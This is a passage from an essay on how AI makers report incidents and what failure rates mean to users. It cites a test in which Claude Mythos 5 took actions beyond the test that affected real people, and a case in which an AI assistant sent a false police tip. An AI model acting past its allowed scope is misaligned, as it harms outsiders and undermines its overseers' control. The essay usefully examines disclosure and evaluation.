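Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a far higher rate for a related failure. In 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off.

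None of the three figures is the rate for a paralegal who asks for a contract summary. To be useful to her, a report would have to give the rate for work like hers, with the safeguards and permissions her tool has. If her assistant can't submit forms or send messages, the police tip gives her almost no reason to read more contracts herself. If it can, she might require it to ask before sending anything.

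Counting incidents is also a poor way to compare makers, because those that search harder find more. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records that contained the fourth case, which the company found only when it searched again. Bot Mutiny cites a Verge report that Google did not disclose a similar incident with its Gemini model until The Wall Street Journal asked about it. A user who avoided the maker that had reported the most incidents might choose one that had searched less carefully or published less.

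To test whether giving a failure rate helps, researchers could tell some users only the story of the police tip and give others the same story with a rate and a list of the affected uses. They could then record what each group checks over the next few weeks, because asking only about trust on the day would mostly measure alarm.

### Who must be told

The law requires makers to report some incidents to state governments, but not to users. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027. Both laws are aimed at catastrophic risks, so they don't cover a wrong notice period and probably wouldn't cover the false police tip. Even if they did, a reporting deadline would have done little about the 72 days in which nobody had noticed the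 tip.
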